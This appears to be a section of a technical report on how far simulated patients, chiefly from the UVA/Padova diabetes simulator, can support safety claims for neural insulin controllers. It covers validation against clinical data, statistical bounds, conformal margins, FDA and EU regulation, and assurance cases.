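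Developers can reduce the problem by restricting what may change. The forecaster in the predictive shield keeps its network fixed and adapts to each patient by recalculating a small set of weights that combine its internal forecasts. A tester could vary such weights across their whole permitted range before release, and any dose limits outside the network would still apply. Adapting reduced the average forecast error here by only 1% to 10%, depending on the group of patients. For a gain of that size, a manufacturer might reasonably freeze the controller and release occasional updates, testing each one.

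## Checking how far the simulator can be trusted

Freezing a controller ensures that people wear the version that passed the test, but the test used simulated nights, which can differ from real nights in three ways.

The patient distribution can be wrong even if every equation is right. If 1 real person in 50 absorbs insulin very slowly and the program draws such a person 1 time in 500, the test counts these people a tenth as much as it should. The equations can also be wrong or leave out a mechanism, so that no choice of parameters reproduces, for example, what a body does during a fever. Finally, the simulator can omit things that people and hardware do, such as a wearer taking insulin for dinner and falling asleep before eating, or the pump's tube coming loose in bed.

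Behaviour is probably the hardest of these to model. Kovatchev lists mistimed insulin, missed meals and excessive exercise among the events that upset glucose. Kovatchev also notes that known variables could predict only about 8% of severe glucose lows in a trial of intensive insulin treatment. A later model that included each person's history and awareness of lows predicted 18%.

### Three versions of the UVA/Padova simulator

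Dalla Man and colleagues explain that the developers of the 2008 version adjusted only the average parameters for type 1 diabetes, so the simulated patients varied in the same way as people without diabetes. *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016) reports that several years later, nobody had yet checked the simulator against clinical data from people with type 1 diabetes.

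The 2008 version produced too few lows. One likely reason is that insulin acts more strongly on tissues once glucose falls below a certain level, which its equations ignored. The 2013 version multiplies insulin's action by

1 + r<sub>1</sub> × risk

where r<sub>1</sub> is a constant for each patient. The risk term is zero when glucose is at or above the patient's usual fasting level. It grows as glucose falls and stops growing at 60 mg/dL. A given amount of insulin therefore pulls glucose down harder when it is already low.

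Dalla Man and colleagues tested this idea on 32 people with type 1 diabetes, whose glucose they lowered by 1 mg/dL a minute until it reached 50 mg/dL. They fitted a simpler model with the same risk term to the data above 60 mg/dL and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were too low, which the researchers had expected because the model left out the hormones that counteract low glucose. The result fits their explanation, but it can't show that the risk term is the right size, because a term that was somewhat too strong would also have made the predictions too low.

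The 2013 version also added glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose. People with diabetes gradually lose their glucagon response, and the simulator assumes that this loss is slow. Dalla Man and colleagues acknowledge that not all studies agree on this. If the loss is faster, simulated patients recover from episodes of low glucose that would continue in real patients. The glucagon parameters came from a separate dataset, so the developers set their correlations with the original parameters to zero. If people who are very sensitive to insulin also tend to have a weak glucagon response, the simulator will produce too few patients with both traits.

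A new filter discards implausible patients. It removes the 5% of randomly drawn patients furthest from the average, along with adults and adolescents who need less than 1 unit of insulin per 30 grams of carbohydrate. Some of the removed patients are impossible bodies created by the random drawing, but others may resemble real people with unusually low insulin needs.

Both versions were valid for only a single meal. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) extended the simulator to a full day by letting insulin sensitivity vary, and added new models of sensor error. Visentin's thesis describes the sensitivity data, which came from 20 people. Visentin sorted them into seven daily patterns, about three people per pattern. Sensitivity was lowest at breakfast on average, but the difference was not statistically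 significant.

Researchers don't always use the newest version. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* (2022) used a version without daily variation to avoid altering the FDA-approved model. Simglucose, the free Python program, reproduces the 2008 version, so a controller trained in it is exposed to too few episodes of low blood glucose. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* used Simglucose to test a neural controller and cites the FDA's approval of the UVA/Padova simulator as a reason to trust the results.

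### Comparing simulated lows with real ones

Visentin compared the first two versions of the simulator with data from 24 adults who each spent two 22-hour sessions in a clinic. Each session included dinner and breakfast, which gave 96 glucose curves in total. For each curve, Visentin gave the same meal and insulin to 100 simulated adults and picked the one whose glucose matched best.

| | Real adults | 2008 version | 2013 version |
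|---|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (mg/dL) | 156.9 | 155.9 | 157.3 |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.04% | 2.52% | 6.22% |
| Number of lows | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Acceptable match during lows | – | 40.7% | 86.4% |

Both versions matched the real average glucose to within 1 mg/dL, yet the 2008 version produced only about half as many lows as the real data. A good match on averages is therefore weak evidence about a safety property. The 2013 version came much closer to the real number of lows but overestimated the time spent in them by about 50%. Its lows must have lasted roughly 1.8 times as long as the real ones, which matters for a property that requires 15 minutes below 54 mg/dL.

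These figures make both versions look better than they are, because Visentin chose the best of 100 candidates after seeing the real curve. Choosing this way can show that a similar simulated patient exists, but not that the simulator draws such patients as often as they occur in reality. Matching the same person's dinner and breakfast usually required different simulated patients.

Visentin also tried limiting the search to simulated adults with a similar insulin-to-carbohydrate setting. This failed for eight curves, all of which contained lows. Visentin attributes the failures to these people's own settings being too aggressive, whereas the simulated adults with similar settings really did need that much insulin. This is plausible. Another difference is that the simulator calculates an ideal setting for every patient, while real people often live with a bad one. A tester who uses the ideal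 settings therefore leaves out a common cause of lows.

In a second study, Visentin fitted the 2013 model to 141 sessions from 47 adults. The model fit well only after Visentin allowed meal absorption and insulin sensitivity to change between meals. The test was also easier than it looks, because the method started from the simulator's own parameter distribution, which pulls the estimates towards it. Visentin also used measured blood insulin as an input, so the study did not test how the model simulates insulin moving from the pump to the blood.

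It remains unclear whether the simulator's insulin sensitivities are right. Visentin found no statistically significant difference between the fitted values and the simulator's distribution. But according to Resalat and colleagues, a published study of the same 47 people showed sensitivities about 30% below the simulator's. If that is correct, real people would respond less to a given dose than the simulated patients do, and the simulator would exaggerate this danger.

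### Exercise, illness and other omissions

Visentin removed the exercise sessions from the 47 adults' data before fitting the model, because the simulator could not represent them. A September 2026 review, *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, still lists "rigid exercise modeling" as a limitation of the newer version, along with limited handling of fat and protein in meals. Fat matters overnight because a fatty meal such as pizza can keep glucose high for hours, and a controller may still be giving insulin for it when the wearer goes to sleep.

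Researchers can add an exercise model to the simulator, but they disagree about what it should contain. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* compares three exercise models. One represents the liver's extra glucose production, the depletion of its stores and the muscles' higher glucose uptake separately, while others combine all these effects into higher uptake. Intense exercise such as sprinting can even raise blood glucose, which a model built for jogging will predict incorrectly.

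The same paper mentions stress and infection as possible additional inputs. Infection usually raises the need for insulin, and recovery lowers it again. A controller that has adapted to the illness may then give too much insulin, and tests on a simulator that doesn't model illness can't reveal this.

Lows can also make later lows more dangerous. Kovatchev describes a "vicious cycle" in which repeated lows weaken the body's defences and the person's ability to notice the next one. The equations that Dalla Man and colleagues published for the 2013 version have no term for this. A single-night test could partly allow for it by sampling some patients with weak defences. This omission matters more for a claim about a whole year, because one bad night changes the risk on the following nights.

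Hardware failures can make the controller's estimate of the patient's state wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe failures of the infusion set (the tube and needle that carry insulin into the body) in which glucose keeps rising even though the pump delivers increasing amounts of insulin. The controller counts that insulin as active, so it may withhold further doses while the patient gets closer to ketoacidosis.

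### When a simulation matches a trial

Resalat and colleagues published the fairest comparison of simulated and real patients. Twenty adults had used an automated system for three and a half days, once with insulin alone and once with insulin and glucagon. The researchers matched each person to a simulated patient by weight and daily insulin, then ran the same control algorithm on the simulated patients with the same meals. This was closer to a real prediction than Visentin's comparison because the researchers didn't use glucose curves to choose the simulated patients. The table shows averages and standard deviations.

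| | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin only: time in range | 74.3% ± 8.1 | 78.1% ± 5.1 |
| Insulin only: time below 70 mg/dL | 2.8% ± 1.7 | 3.4% ± 1.3 |
| With glucagon: time in range | 71.9% ± 10.9 | 75.6% ± 5.5 |
| With glucagon: time below 70 mg/dL | 1.3% ± 1.0 | 0.9% ± 0.8 |

None of the differences between the averages was statistically significant, and an error of about four percentage points in time in range is respectable. But a study of 20 people can easily miss a moderate difference.

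The spread is a bigger concern, because the simulated patients were too similar to one another. If time in range followed a bell curve in both groups, about 2.2% of real users of the insulin-only system would spend less than 58% of their time in range, compared with about 0.004% of simulated users, a share roughly 500 times lower. The bell curve is only an approximation, but the example shows how a small error in the average and a moderate error in the spread can produce a huge error in the tail.

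The simulator also overestimated the benefit of glucagon. Adding glucagon reduced the time below 70 mg/dL by 2.5 percentage points in simulation and by 1.5 points in people. The simulator overestimated this time without glucagon and underestimated it with glucagon. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they illustrate why an error measured with one treatment may not apply to another.

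Other comparisons are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues report that two controllers kept simulated glucose in a safe range 93% and 79% of the time, compared with 66% in a clinical trial. The trial used different controllers, so the gap could come from better control, simulated patients who were too easy to treat, or both.

### A bound on the real failure probability

If the tester knew how different simulated and real nights are, a simple inequality would turn the simulated result into a claim about real people:

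p<sub>real</sub> ≤ p<sub>sim</sub> + d

Here p<sub>sim</sub> and p<sub>real</sub> are the probabilities that the same controller fails in simulation and in reality, and d is the total variation distance between simulated and real nights. This distance is the largest difference between an event's probability in simulation and its probability in reality, over all events that a night could contain, such as "glucose falls below 60 before midnight". Failing the safety property is one of these events, so p<sub>sim</sub> and p<sub>real</sub> differ by at most d.

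Suppose d is 2% and the test has shown with 95% confidence that p<sub>sim</sub> is at most 0.1%. The upper bound on the real failure probability is then 2.1%, which is 21 times the limit. Running three million failure-free nights instead of 2,995 would lower the bound only to 2.0001%.

The inequality gives a worst case. Suppose the controller fails on exactly 0.1% of simulated nights, and 98% of real nights are just like the simulated ones. On the other 2% the wearer is ill, which the simulator leaves out. If the controller failed on all of those nights, the real failure probability would be almost 2.1%. If it failed on 5% of them, the real failure probability would be about 0.2%. The inequality has to allow for the first case because d measures how large the error is, not whether it makes lows more likely.

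Even a distance of 2% would require a very accurate simulator. Suppose the lowest glucose of each night follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL. If the simulated curve is shifted by just 1 mg/dL from the real one, the distance is about 2%. A comparison with 24 people is far too small to detect such a shift.

Small errors also accumulate during the night. Suppose that at every five-minute step, given the same history, the simulated and real distributions of what happens next are within 0.1% of each other. A simulated night can then be paired with a real one so that, if they have matched so far, they also match at the next step with a probability of at least 99.9%. An eight-hour night has 96 steps, so the chance that they differ at some point is at most 96 × 0.1% = 9.6%. To keep the distance for the whole night at 0.05%, the error at each step would have to be about 0.0005%.

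Real glucose often drifts back towards its usual level after a small disturbance, so errors don't always build up like this. But a tester who relies on this has to show that it happens with the controller under test, because the return depends largely on the controller.

### Why model error depends on the controller

The calculation for the 96 steps assumed the same error everywhere, but a simulator is more accurate in situations that researchers have observed often. The distance for the whole night is at most the average error in the situations that the controller reaches at each step, summed over all steps. A new controller can therefore increase the distance even if the simulator stays the same.

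Suppose the simulator's error per step is 0.02% in familiar situations but 1% when glucose is near 100 mg/dL with a lot of insulin still active, because the controllers in earlier trials seldom allowed that. An old controller that spends 0.1% of its steps in that state has a bound of about 2.0% for the night. With the same simulator, a neural controller that doses aggressively after dinner and spends 5% of its steps there has a bound of about 6.6%.

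*Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* (Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect clearly, because the "real" patients in its experiment were also simulated, which made it possible to check every prediction. The experiment compared two forecasting models. One was a neural network trained on 70 days of data per patient from ordinary treatment, in which the mealtime insulin dose is almost proportional to the carbohydrate eaten. The other came from Loop, an open-source insulin system, and uses written rules to calculate the effects of food and insulin separately.

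On new data from ordinary treatment, the network predicted glucose half an hour ahead with a typical error of 11.6 mg/dL, compared with 18.5 for Loop. Lee and colleagues then used each model to choose insulin doses. At every meal, the program generated 50 random doses, forecast four hours of glucose for each and gave the dose with the lowest predicted risk. The median time in range was 77% with the network and 86% with Loop, and the network also caused more lows.

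The network failed because it had to make predictions for combinations of food and insulin that it had not been trained on. Its typical error four hours ahead was 23 mg/dL for familiar combinations and 63 mg/dL for unfamiliar ones, while Loop's was about 50 mg/dL for both. Lee and colleagues expect networks to outperform rules once developers train them to separate the effects of food and insulin, and they do not conclude that rules are better in general. Their experiment shows that an error measured under one way of dosing can be a very poor estimate of the error under another.

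A simulator built from physiological equations should predict the effects of unusual doses better than that network did, because it represents food and insulin separately. But its parameters still come from data on particular treatments, and the number of lows in the 2008 version shows that the equations can be wrong where data are scarce.

Optimisation makes this worse, because choosing the dose with the highest predicted benefit favours doses whose benefit the model overestimates. Suppose 50 doses are equally good and the model's errors about them are independent, with a standard deviation of one unit of predicted benefit. The dose that looks best will appear about 2.25 units better than average, entirely because of error. Reinforcement learning repeats such choices millions of times, so a trained controller can come to depend on errors such as simulated insulin that fades too fast.

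The simulator records glucose, its rate of change and the active insulin at every step, so a tester can check how often the new controller reaches combinations that no participant in the validation studies reached. If that happens on 5% of steps, the validation studies provide no direct evidence about those steps. A network that closely imitates an older controller should reach such combinations less often than one trained from scratch.

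### Widening the distribution

Testers most often respond to these problems by making the simulated patients more varied than real people are thought to be. They can raise insulin sensitivity by 30%, slow absorption, strengthen uncertain correlations and add nights with fever or a loose infusion set. If the controller passes under every plausible combination, the exact distribution matters less.

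Distributionally robust methods give a guaranteed upper bound on the real failure probability. The tester assumes that the real distribution lies within some distance of the simulated one and calculates the highest failure probability that any distribution within that distance could have. The result depends heavily on how the tester measures distance.

With total variation distance, the worst case is again p<sub>sim</sub> + d. A stronger assumption is that no kind of night is more than, say, three times as common in reality as in the simulator. The real failure probability is then at most three times the simulated one. To support the 0.1% limit, the tester needs to show that p<sub>sim</sub> is at most a third of that limit, which takes 8,986 failure-free runs, a number that is easy to simulate.

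The Kullback-Leibler divergence lies between these two. It is the average, over real nights, of the logarithm of how much more common each night is in reality than in the simulator. Suppose failure depends only on the night's lowest glucose, which again follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL, and that real glucose falls 2.8 mg/dL lower than simulated glucose. The divergence is then 0.01 and the total variation distance about 5.6%. If p<sub>sim</sub> is 0.1%, the possible conclusions are:

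| What the tester knows | Highest real failure probability |
|---|---|
| The exact shift in glucose | 0.16% |
| A divergence of at most 0.01 | 0.82% |
| A total variation distance of at most 5.6% | 5.7% |

The better results require the tester to know more about the simulator, and that knowledge has to come from outside it. Limits on the ratio or the divergence become useless if the simulator never produces an event that happens in reality. If a simulator has no fevers, for example, the ratio of the real probability of a night with fever to the simulated probability is infinite. This is a practical reason to avoid hard cut-offs such as the 5% filter in the 2013 version, and to include rare illnesses and faults with at least a small probability.

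If the tester widens the simulated population to include patients who could not exist, a good controller will fail, or the developers will make it so cautious that glucose stays high all night. Changing the parameters also cannot add a mechanism that the equations lack.

### Other simulators and replayed nights

A second simulator with different equations can reveal errors that wider parameter ranges in the first can't. The Cambridge simulator would be a natural candidate for an overnight test. Resalat and colleagues mention that its developers checked it against overnight clinical data, though it has only 18 simulated patients.

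Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than disagreement, because simulators are often built on the same earlier models. The three exercise models in the metamodel paper, for instance, all build on the same glucose model from 1979. If two simulators both leave out illness, neither will show that a controller is dangerous during illness.

Replay starts from a real person's records instead. A program fits a simulated patient to the recorded glucose, meals and insulin, then changes the insulin and calculates what would have happened. This keeps the real meal times and some of the irregularity of real behaviour. Replay can also be clinically useful. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* describes a randomised trial in which individual simulated "twins" were used to help adjust the settings of people on automated insulin delivery every two weeks. Time in range improved over six months.

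Changing a pump setting slightly keeps the patient close to the recorded situation, but a new neural controller may not. The record doesn't show how that person would have responded to a very different dose. A close fit to the recorded doses doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for very different ones, as the network in the experiment by Lee and colleagues showed. Visentin's matches also suggest that a twin fitted to someone's response to dinner could be wrong about that person's response to breakfast.

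A harder test would be to predict a night under a different controller. The 47 adults in Visentin's second study each had one session with their usual pump treatment and two under automatic control. Visentin pooled the sessions, but a researcher could fit each person's parameters to the usual-treatment session and predict the two automatic ones. The errors would show how accurate the model remains when the controller changes.

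### Safety margins from real nights

Conformal prediction can turn such errors into a guarantee without assuming that they follow a bell curve. For each of n real nights, the tester simulates the same patient and meals with the same controller and records the furthest that real glucose fell below simulated glucose. If the next night comes from the same source as the first n, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1, so the chance that it exceeds all the previous errors is at most 1 / (n + 1).

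Suppose the largest error in 99 nights is 25 mg/dL. The tester raises the threshold in the safety property from 54 to 79 mg/dL and repeats the statistical test. If a simulated night passes at 79 and the real night is never more than 25 mg/dL lower, the real night passes at 54. The real failure probability is then at most 1 percentage point higher than the simulated failure probability for the stricter property. This assumes the simulation has the same mix of patients and meals as reality, so the method corrects for errors in the equations but not for errors in that mix.

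The extra 1% is far too large for rare failures. Reducing it to 0.05%, half of the allowed 0.1%, takes data from 1,999 real nights. The largest error across that many nights could easily be 60 mg/dL or more, perhaps because of one loose infusion set. Simulated glucose would then have to stay above about 114 mg/dL almost all the time, which no useful controller could manage.

The nights must also come from the new controller. If they come from an older one, the guarantee weakens by up to the total variation distance between the error distributions under the two controllers, which is unknown. Some versions of the method allow for a limited change, but the tester still has to specify how large the change might be.

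### The cost of real data

Real nights with the new controller include every mechanism, fault and habit that affects it, even those nobody has modelled, but the tester needs many such nights. The table shows what the tester can conclude from failure-free nights if each comes from a different, randomly chosen person.

| Real people, one night each | Upper 95% limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
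| 15 | 18% |
| 142 | 2.1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Fifteen people is a typical size for a first trial of a new controller, and 18% is 180 times the limit. With 142 people, the tester reaches 2.1% without a simulator, the same figure as the simulation gives with a distance of 2%.

Conformal prediction has the same limitation. With 15 nights, the chance that the next error exceeds all the earlier ones is at most 1 in 16, or about 6%, averaged over all the sets of 15 nights the tester might have collected. For the set actually collected, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the chance is at most 18%, as before.

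Trial nights are also safer than ordinary ones. In the sessions with 24 adults, staff took blood every 15 minutes instead of every 30 when a participant had low blood sugar or was about to. At least one of the 47 adults received sugar for a low. Staff should stop a participant from spending 15 minutes below 54 mg/dL, but when they do, the trial can't measure how often the controller alone would have let that happen.

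A small trial can still test the simulator on milder events. Fifteen people produce plenty of readings below 80 mg/dL and some below 70, and the tester can compare how often these occur in the trial and in simulation with the same controller. A clear mismatch would be a good reason to stop and repair the model. Even if the frequencies agree, the tester still has to rely on the model's equations between 70 and 54 mg/dL, where insulin's action changes and glucagon responses differ most between people.

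## Putting the result before a regulator

Since 2008, the FDA has accepted tests on simulated patients as evidence about insulin controllers. Whether that evidence is enough depends on the decision it has to support, and the first such decision was modest.

### What FDA accepted in 2008

In January 2008, the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of insulin controllers, as Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009) report in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*. That April, the agency allowed a closed-loop trial on people with only simulation evidence for the algorithm's safety and effectiveness. The University of Virginia said this cut development time from several years to six months.

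The simulator replaced animal tests but not the human trial. Kovatchev and colleagues call simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". They reasonably argue that a large simulated population reflects the differences between people better than a small animal study. Skipping the animal tests also left a fair amount of room for error, because staff in a first trial can give sugar if the controller makes a mistake.

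The developers checked the simulated patients against real data on how far insulin lowers glucose, on glucose in children, and on moderate lows that researchers had induced in adults. None of these comparisons measures how often a rare, severe low happens at home.

FDA accepted a particular simulator for a particular purpose. The developers had to submit the 2013 version separately, and did so that April, according to Dalla Man and colleagues. Passing in Simglucose, the free copy of the 2008 version, is not the same as passing in the software FDA accepted, and even passing in that software would not mean that FDA had accepted the controller.

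The decision changed practice. Patek, Bequette and colleagues (2009), in *In silico preclinical trials*, a guide with the same main title, set out a procedure for simulated testing to help developers get permission for human trials. A later review, *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, reports that nobody had used animal experiments to design these algorithms since the decision. The more recent *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* describes such an experiment, on the grounds that simulations cannot include every disturbance.

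### The 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers insulin pumps, ventilators, automated anaesthesia systems and similar devices. Its recommendations are not binding, so a manufacturer can use another approach that meets the legal requirements.

The guidance describes two kinds of simulated test. In entirely virtual testing, the sensor, controller, pump and patient are all software. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real device treats a simulated patient. Test equipment measures how much the pump delivers and passes the amount to the patient model, then converts the simulated glucose into a signal the device can read. This setup can reveal problems that a virtual test misses, such as a delayed message between the sensor and the pump.

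Hardware tests run in real time, so 2,995 twelve-hour nights would take about four years on one device. A more practical plan is to run all the nights virtually, replay a few dozen, including the worst, on the hardware, and check that the doses match.

FDA notes that the patient model used to design a controller will generally differ from the one used to evaluate it, such as a simple model for design and a more detailed one for evaluation. Developers who train a network by reinforcement learning and test it in the same simulator depart from this practice. Testing in a second simulator solves the problem only if separate evidence shows that the second simulator is accurate.

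FDA also recommends comparing the patient model's predictions with experimental or clinical data not used to build the model. The manufacturer should explain why the processes missing from the model are unlikely to affect the results. For an overnight insulin test, that means explaining why exercise and illness can be left out, which would be difficult.

Another recommendation is to stress-test the finished device under realistic worst-case conditions. Falsification, a directed search for failures, suits this better than random sampling, so a submission should include it as well as the statistical test.

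For a machine-learned controller, FDA asks manufacturers to describe:

- the model's architecture and implementation parameters
- the training process and how they collected the data
- how they divided the data between training and testing
- how the patients and methods behind the training and testing represent the intended patients and use.

If the data came from a simulator, the last item has to cover the distribution of simulated patients and any real patients it was based on. These items are requests for information rather than performance standards. FDA says the guidance is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and advises manufacturers to discuss their test plan with the agency through a Q-Submission, a formal request for feedback.

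The guidance sets no acceptable failure probability and does not mention statistical model checking. Manufacturers choose specifications such as response time and overshoot and justify them through risk analysis. A limit of 1 failure in 1,000 nights would therefore be the manufacturer's proposal, and FDA could reject the limit even if the controller met it.

### How much evidence a simulator needs

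FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) addresses whether a simulator can be trusted. It builds on ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The FDA guidance applies to models based on physical or physiological principles and excludes machine-learning models. It therefore covers a glucose simulator made of physiological equations, but not the neural controller. If the simulator contains a neural network, the guidance covers only the physiological part.

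FDA staff explained the method in a webinar with the same title (2024). The manufacturer first states the question of interest, which has to be about the real world and narrower than "Is the device safe?" The manufacturer then defines the context of use, which covers what the model represents and how its results will help answer the question alongside any other evidence.

The manufacturer then rates the model risk, the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. Influence is how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence. Consequence is how severe and how probable the harm from a wrong decision could be. The manufacturer rates both and finds the overall level of model risk on a grid, without multiplying the ratings, though people often describe model risk as influence times consequence.

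Here is how the neural insulin controller might come out for three questions. The ratings are illustrative.

| Question | Influence of the simulator | Consequence of a wrong answer | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can 20 adults use the controller for a night in a clinic? | High: there are no human data yet | Moderate: staff can treat a low | Medium |
| Does average time in range at home exceed 70%? | Low: a trial measures it directly | Moderate | Low to medium |
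| Is the chance of an overnight failure at home at most 1 in 1,000? | High, even after a trial of 142 people | Severe injury or death | High |

A manufacturer with a clinical trial might get the last row wrong by rating the simulator's influence as low because the submission contains human data. But 142 failure-free nights, each from a different person, are only enough to support an upper limit of 2.1% on the failure rate. Nearly all the evidence on whether the rate is below 1 in 1,000 still comes from the simulator.

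A higher model risk calls for stronger evidence. The manufacturer divides the evidence into factors and chooses a level of rigour for each. For example, the levels for the number of samples in a validation experiment could be one, several, or a statistically relevant number. FDA recommends presenting the plan in a Q-Submission before doing the work. Afterwards, the manufacturer judges whether the evidence is adequate and reports on the model's credibility separately from the simulation results.

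Population-based validation, one of FDA's eight categories of evidence, suits insulin simulators particularly well. Modellers compare the whole range of simulated patients with a real population, without matching each simulated patient to a person. They should compare the spread and the frequency of low glucose as well as the averages. The narrow spread among the simulated patients of Resalat and colleagues would be a serious weakness in a submission about rare failures.

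The process does not produce a number for the simulator's accuracy. An FDA panellist in the webinar said that even V&V 40 gives no quantitative way to score the final credibility, and that the decision often depends on a justification. The regulator therefore has to consider a statistical bound with a precise error rate together with a judgement about the simulator that has no error rate.

Someone in the audience asked whether simulation alone could support approval of a device in class III, FDA's highest risk class. A reviewer answered that it was possible in theory but would be "a hard road to travel", and suggested combining simulated and clinical data. FDA says on a page about its research programme that insufficient or inconsistent information about credibility hampers the use of simulations in submissions.

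### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, insulin-dosing software that works with separate sensors and pumps has its own device category, the interoperable automated glycemic controller. The FDA created the category in December 2019 and added it to the federal regulations in March 2022. Devices in it are class II, the middle risk class, and must meet extra requirements called special controls. One of these, as reproduced by Innolitics, requires clinical data showing that the device performs appropriately for its intended use, so a simulated test alone cannot satisfy it.

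New controllers in this category can use the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under this rule, FDA cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm on 3 December 2025 (FDA, 2025) and Medtronic software that responds to predicted low glucose on 3 February 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026). The category depends on what the software does, so a neural controller could in principle belong to it. Its developers would still have to show that replacing a conventional algorithm with a network does not make the device less safe.

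FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled device software has moved more slowly. The January 2025 draft covers the contents of a submission and the design, deployment and maintenance of the device (Morrison Foerster, 2025). FDA later put the final version on the "B-list" of its guidance agenda, for lower-priority topics.

The rules for updates are further along. FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 (RAPS, 2024) and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Such a plan describes which changes the manufacturer will make to an AI-enabled device and how it will assess them (Knobbe Martens). Once FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

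For the insulin controller, a plan could allow retraining on new data while keeping the network's inputs, size and dose limits fixed. Each new version would have to pass a test on newly drawn patients, using half of the remaining error allowance. It would also have to pass every earlier counterexample and stay close to the previous version's doses on recorded nights. Controllers that learn separately from each wearer would be much harder to fit into such a plan.

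The European Union classifies these devices more strictly. Its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, puts closed-loop systems in class III, the highest class. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device, and the manufacturer must normally carry out a clinical investigation. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and treats AI that forms a safety component of such a device as high-risk. Its requirements include representative data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. The act also lets manufacturers describe future changes in advance, much as FDA's plans do. Neither law sets a maximum failure probability.

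### From a test result to a safety argument

An assurance case is an argument that connects evidence to a safety claim through a series of smaller claims. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2023) presents one for an insulin controller in which a neural network predicts glucose and a separate algorithm uses the prediction to set the dose.

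Their main claim is that the whole controller is safe and effective in treating the patient. They divide it into two smaller claims, first that the dosing algorithm is safe if the predictions are accurate, and second that the prediction network is itself safe and effective. They split the second into claims about the network's development and its deployment. For development, they examine whether the training data are sufficient and use formal verification to check whether the network follows physiological rules, such as that insulin lowers glucose. They leave the deployment claim for later work.

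The network and the dosing algorithm are easier to examine separately, but the two arguments must together show that the whole controller is safe. Bagheri and colleagues propose a limit on the network's mean prediction error. A network can meet such a limit and still be badly wrong on a few nights, and the dosing algorithm must be safe on those nights too. Statistical model checking avoids this problem because every run uses the network and the dosing algorithm together, so its result supports a claim about the whole controller, at least in simulation.

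The published case also shows why the requirements need careful review. One, as printed, requires the controller to give additional insulin while glucose is below its target. This is presumably a misprint, but a proof that a controller met the requirement as written would be evidence that the controller was dangerous. Another requires glucose to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL at all times, although clinicians consider 70% of the time a good result.

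For the overnight requirement, a complete argument needs at least these claims:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The property captures the harm that matters | Clinical review of the threshold, duration and hours |
| Failures are rare enough on simulated nights | Statistical model checking |
| Simulated nights are close enough to real ones | Validation on independent data, a second simulator, trials |
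| Other safeguards cover what the simulator omits | Tests of alarms, dose limits and responses to faults |
| The tested controller is the one in the product | Version records and hardware-in-the-loop replays |

The claims have to share the allowed failure probability. The limit is 0.1%, so if the manufacturer reserves 0.04% for illness, loose infusion sets and other events outside the simulator, 0.06% remains for all other nights. If the manufacturer can also justify that no kind of night is more than three times as common in reality as in the simulator, the simulated failure probability has to be at most 0.02%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 14,978 failure-free runs. The extra runs take little computing time. The 0.04% reserve and the factor of three are much harder to defend, and a reviewer should spend more time on them than on the run count.

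### Two claims from the same data

Suppose the controller completes 2,995 simulated nights without a failure. A manufacturer might write:

> An FDA-accepted simulator has shown with 95% confidence that the controller is safe for 99.9% of patients.

Almost every part of this is wrong. FDA accepted the simulator in place of animal trials, not as a judge of safety at home. The test measured one kind of low, so it says nothing about dangerously high glucose. The 99.9% refers to nights, not patients. And the word "simulated" has disappeared. A defensible version is longer:

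> Version 3 of the controller, including its dose limits, had no failures in 2,995 independent simulated nights, each with a new adult drawn from the attached patient distribution. A failure means simulated blood glucose stays below 54 mg/dL for at least 15 minutes between 8:40 pm and 6:40 am. The developers fixed the number of nights in advance and had run no earlier final test. If the failure probability in this simulator were above 0.1%, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. The simulator omits exercise, illness and infusion-set failures. The result supports a supervised trial in adults but does not establish a failure rate for use at home.

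Before accepting even this version, a reviewer should ask to see:

- the dated test plan and the results of every final test, including failed ones
- proof that the test patients played no part in training or in choosing between networks
- the source of each parameter distribution, and how many drawn patients the program rejected and why
- the result on a second simulator that the developers did not use for training
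- a comparison of simulated and real lows, using data from outside the simulator's development
- how often the controller reached combinations of glucose and active insulin that the validation data do not cover
- the worst nights that a directed search found, and what the developers changed in response
- failure rates for the patients most sensitive to insulin, with enough runs to make them meaningful.

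If a manufacturer cannot provide the fifth or sixth item, its controller may still be good, but the evidence supports a cautious first trial better than a release.

### Trials and monitoring after release

Before the first trial starts, the manufacturer can simulate its exact protocol and record a prediction, such as the number of nights with glucose below 70 mg/dL, so that the trial tests the simulator as well as the controller.

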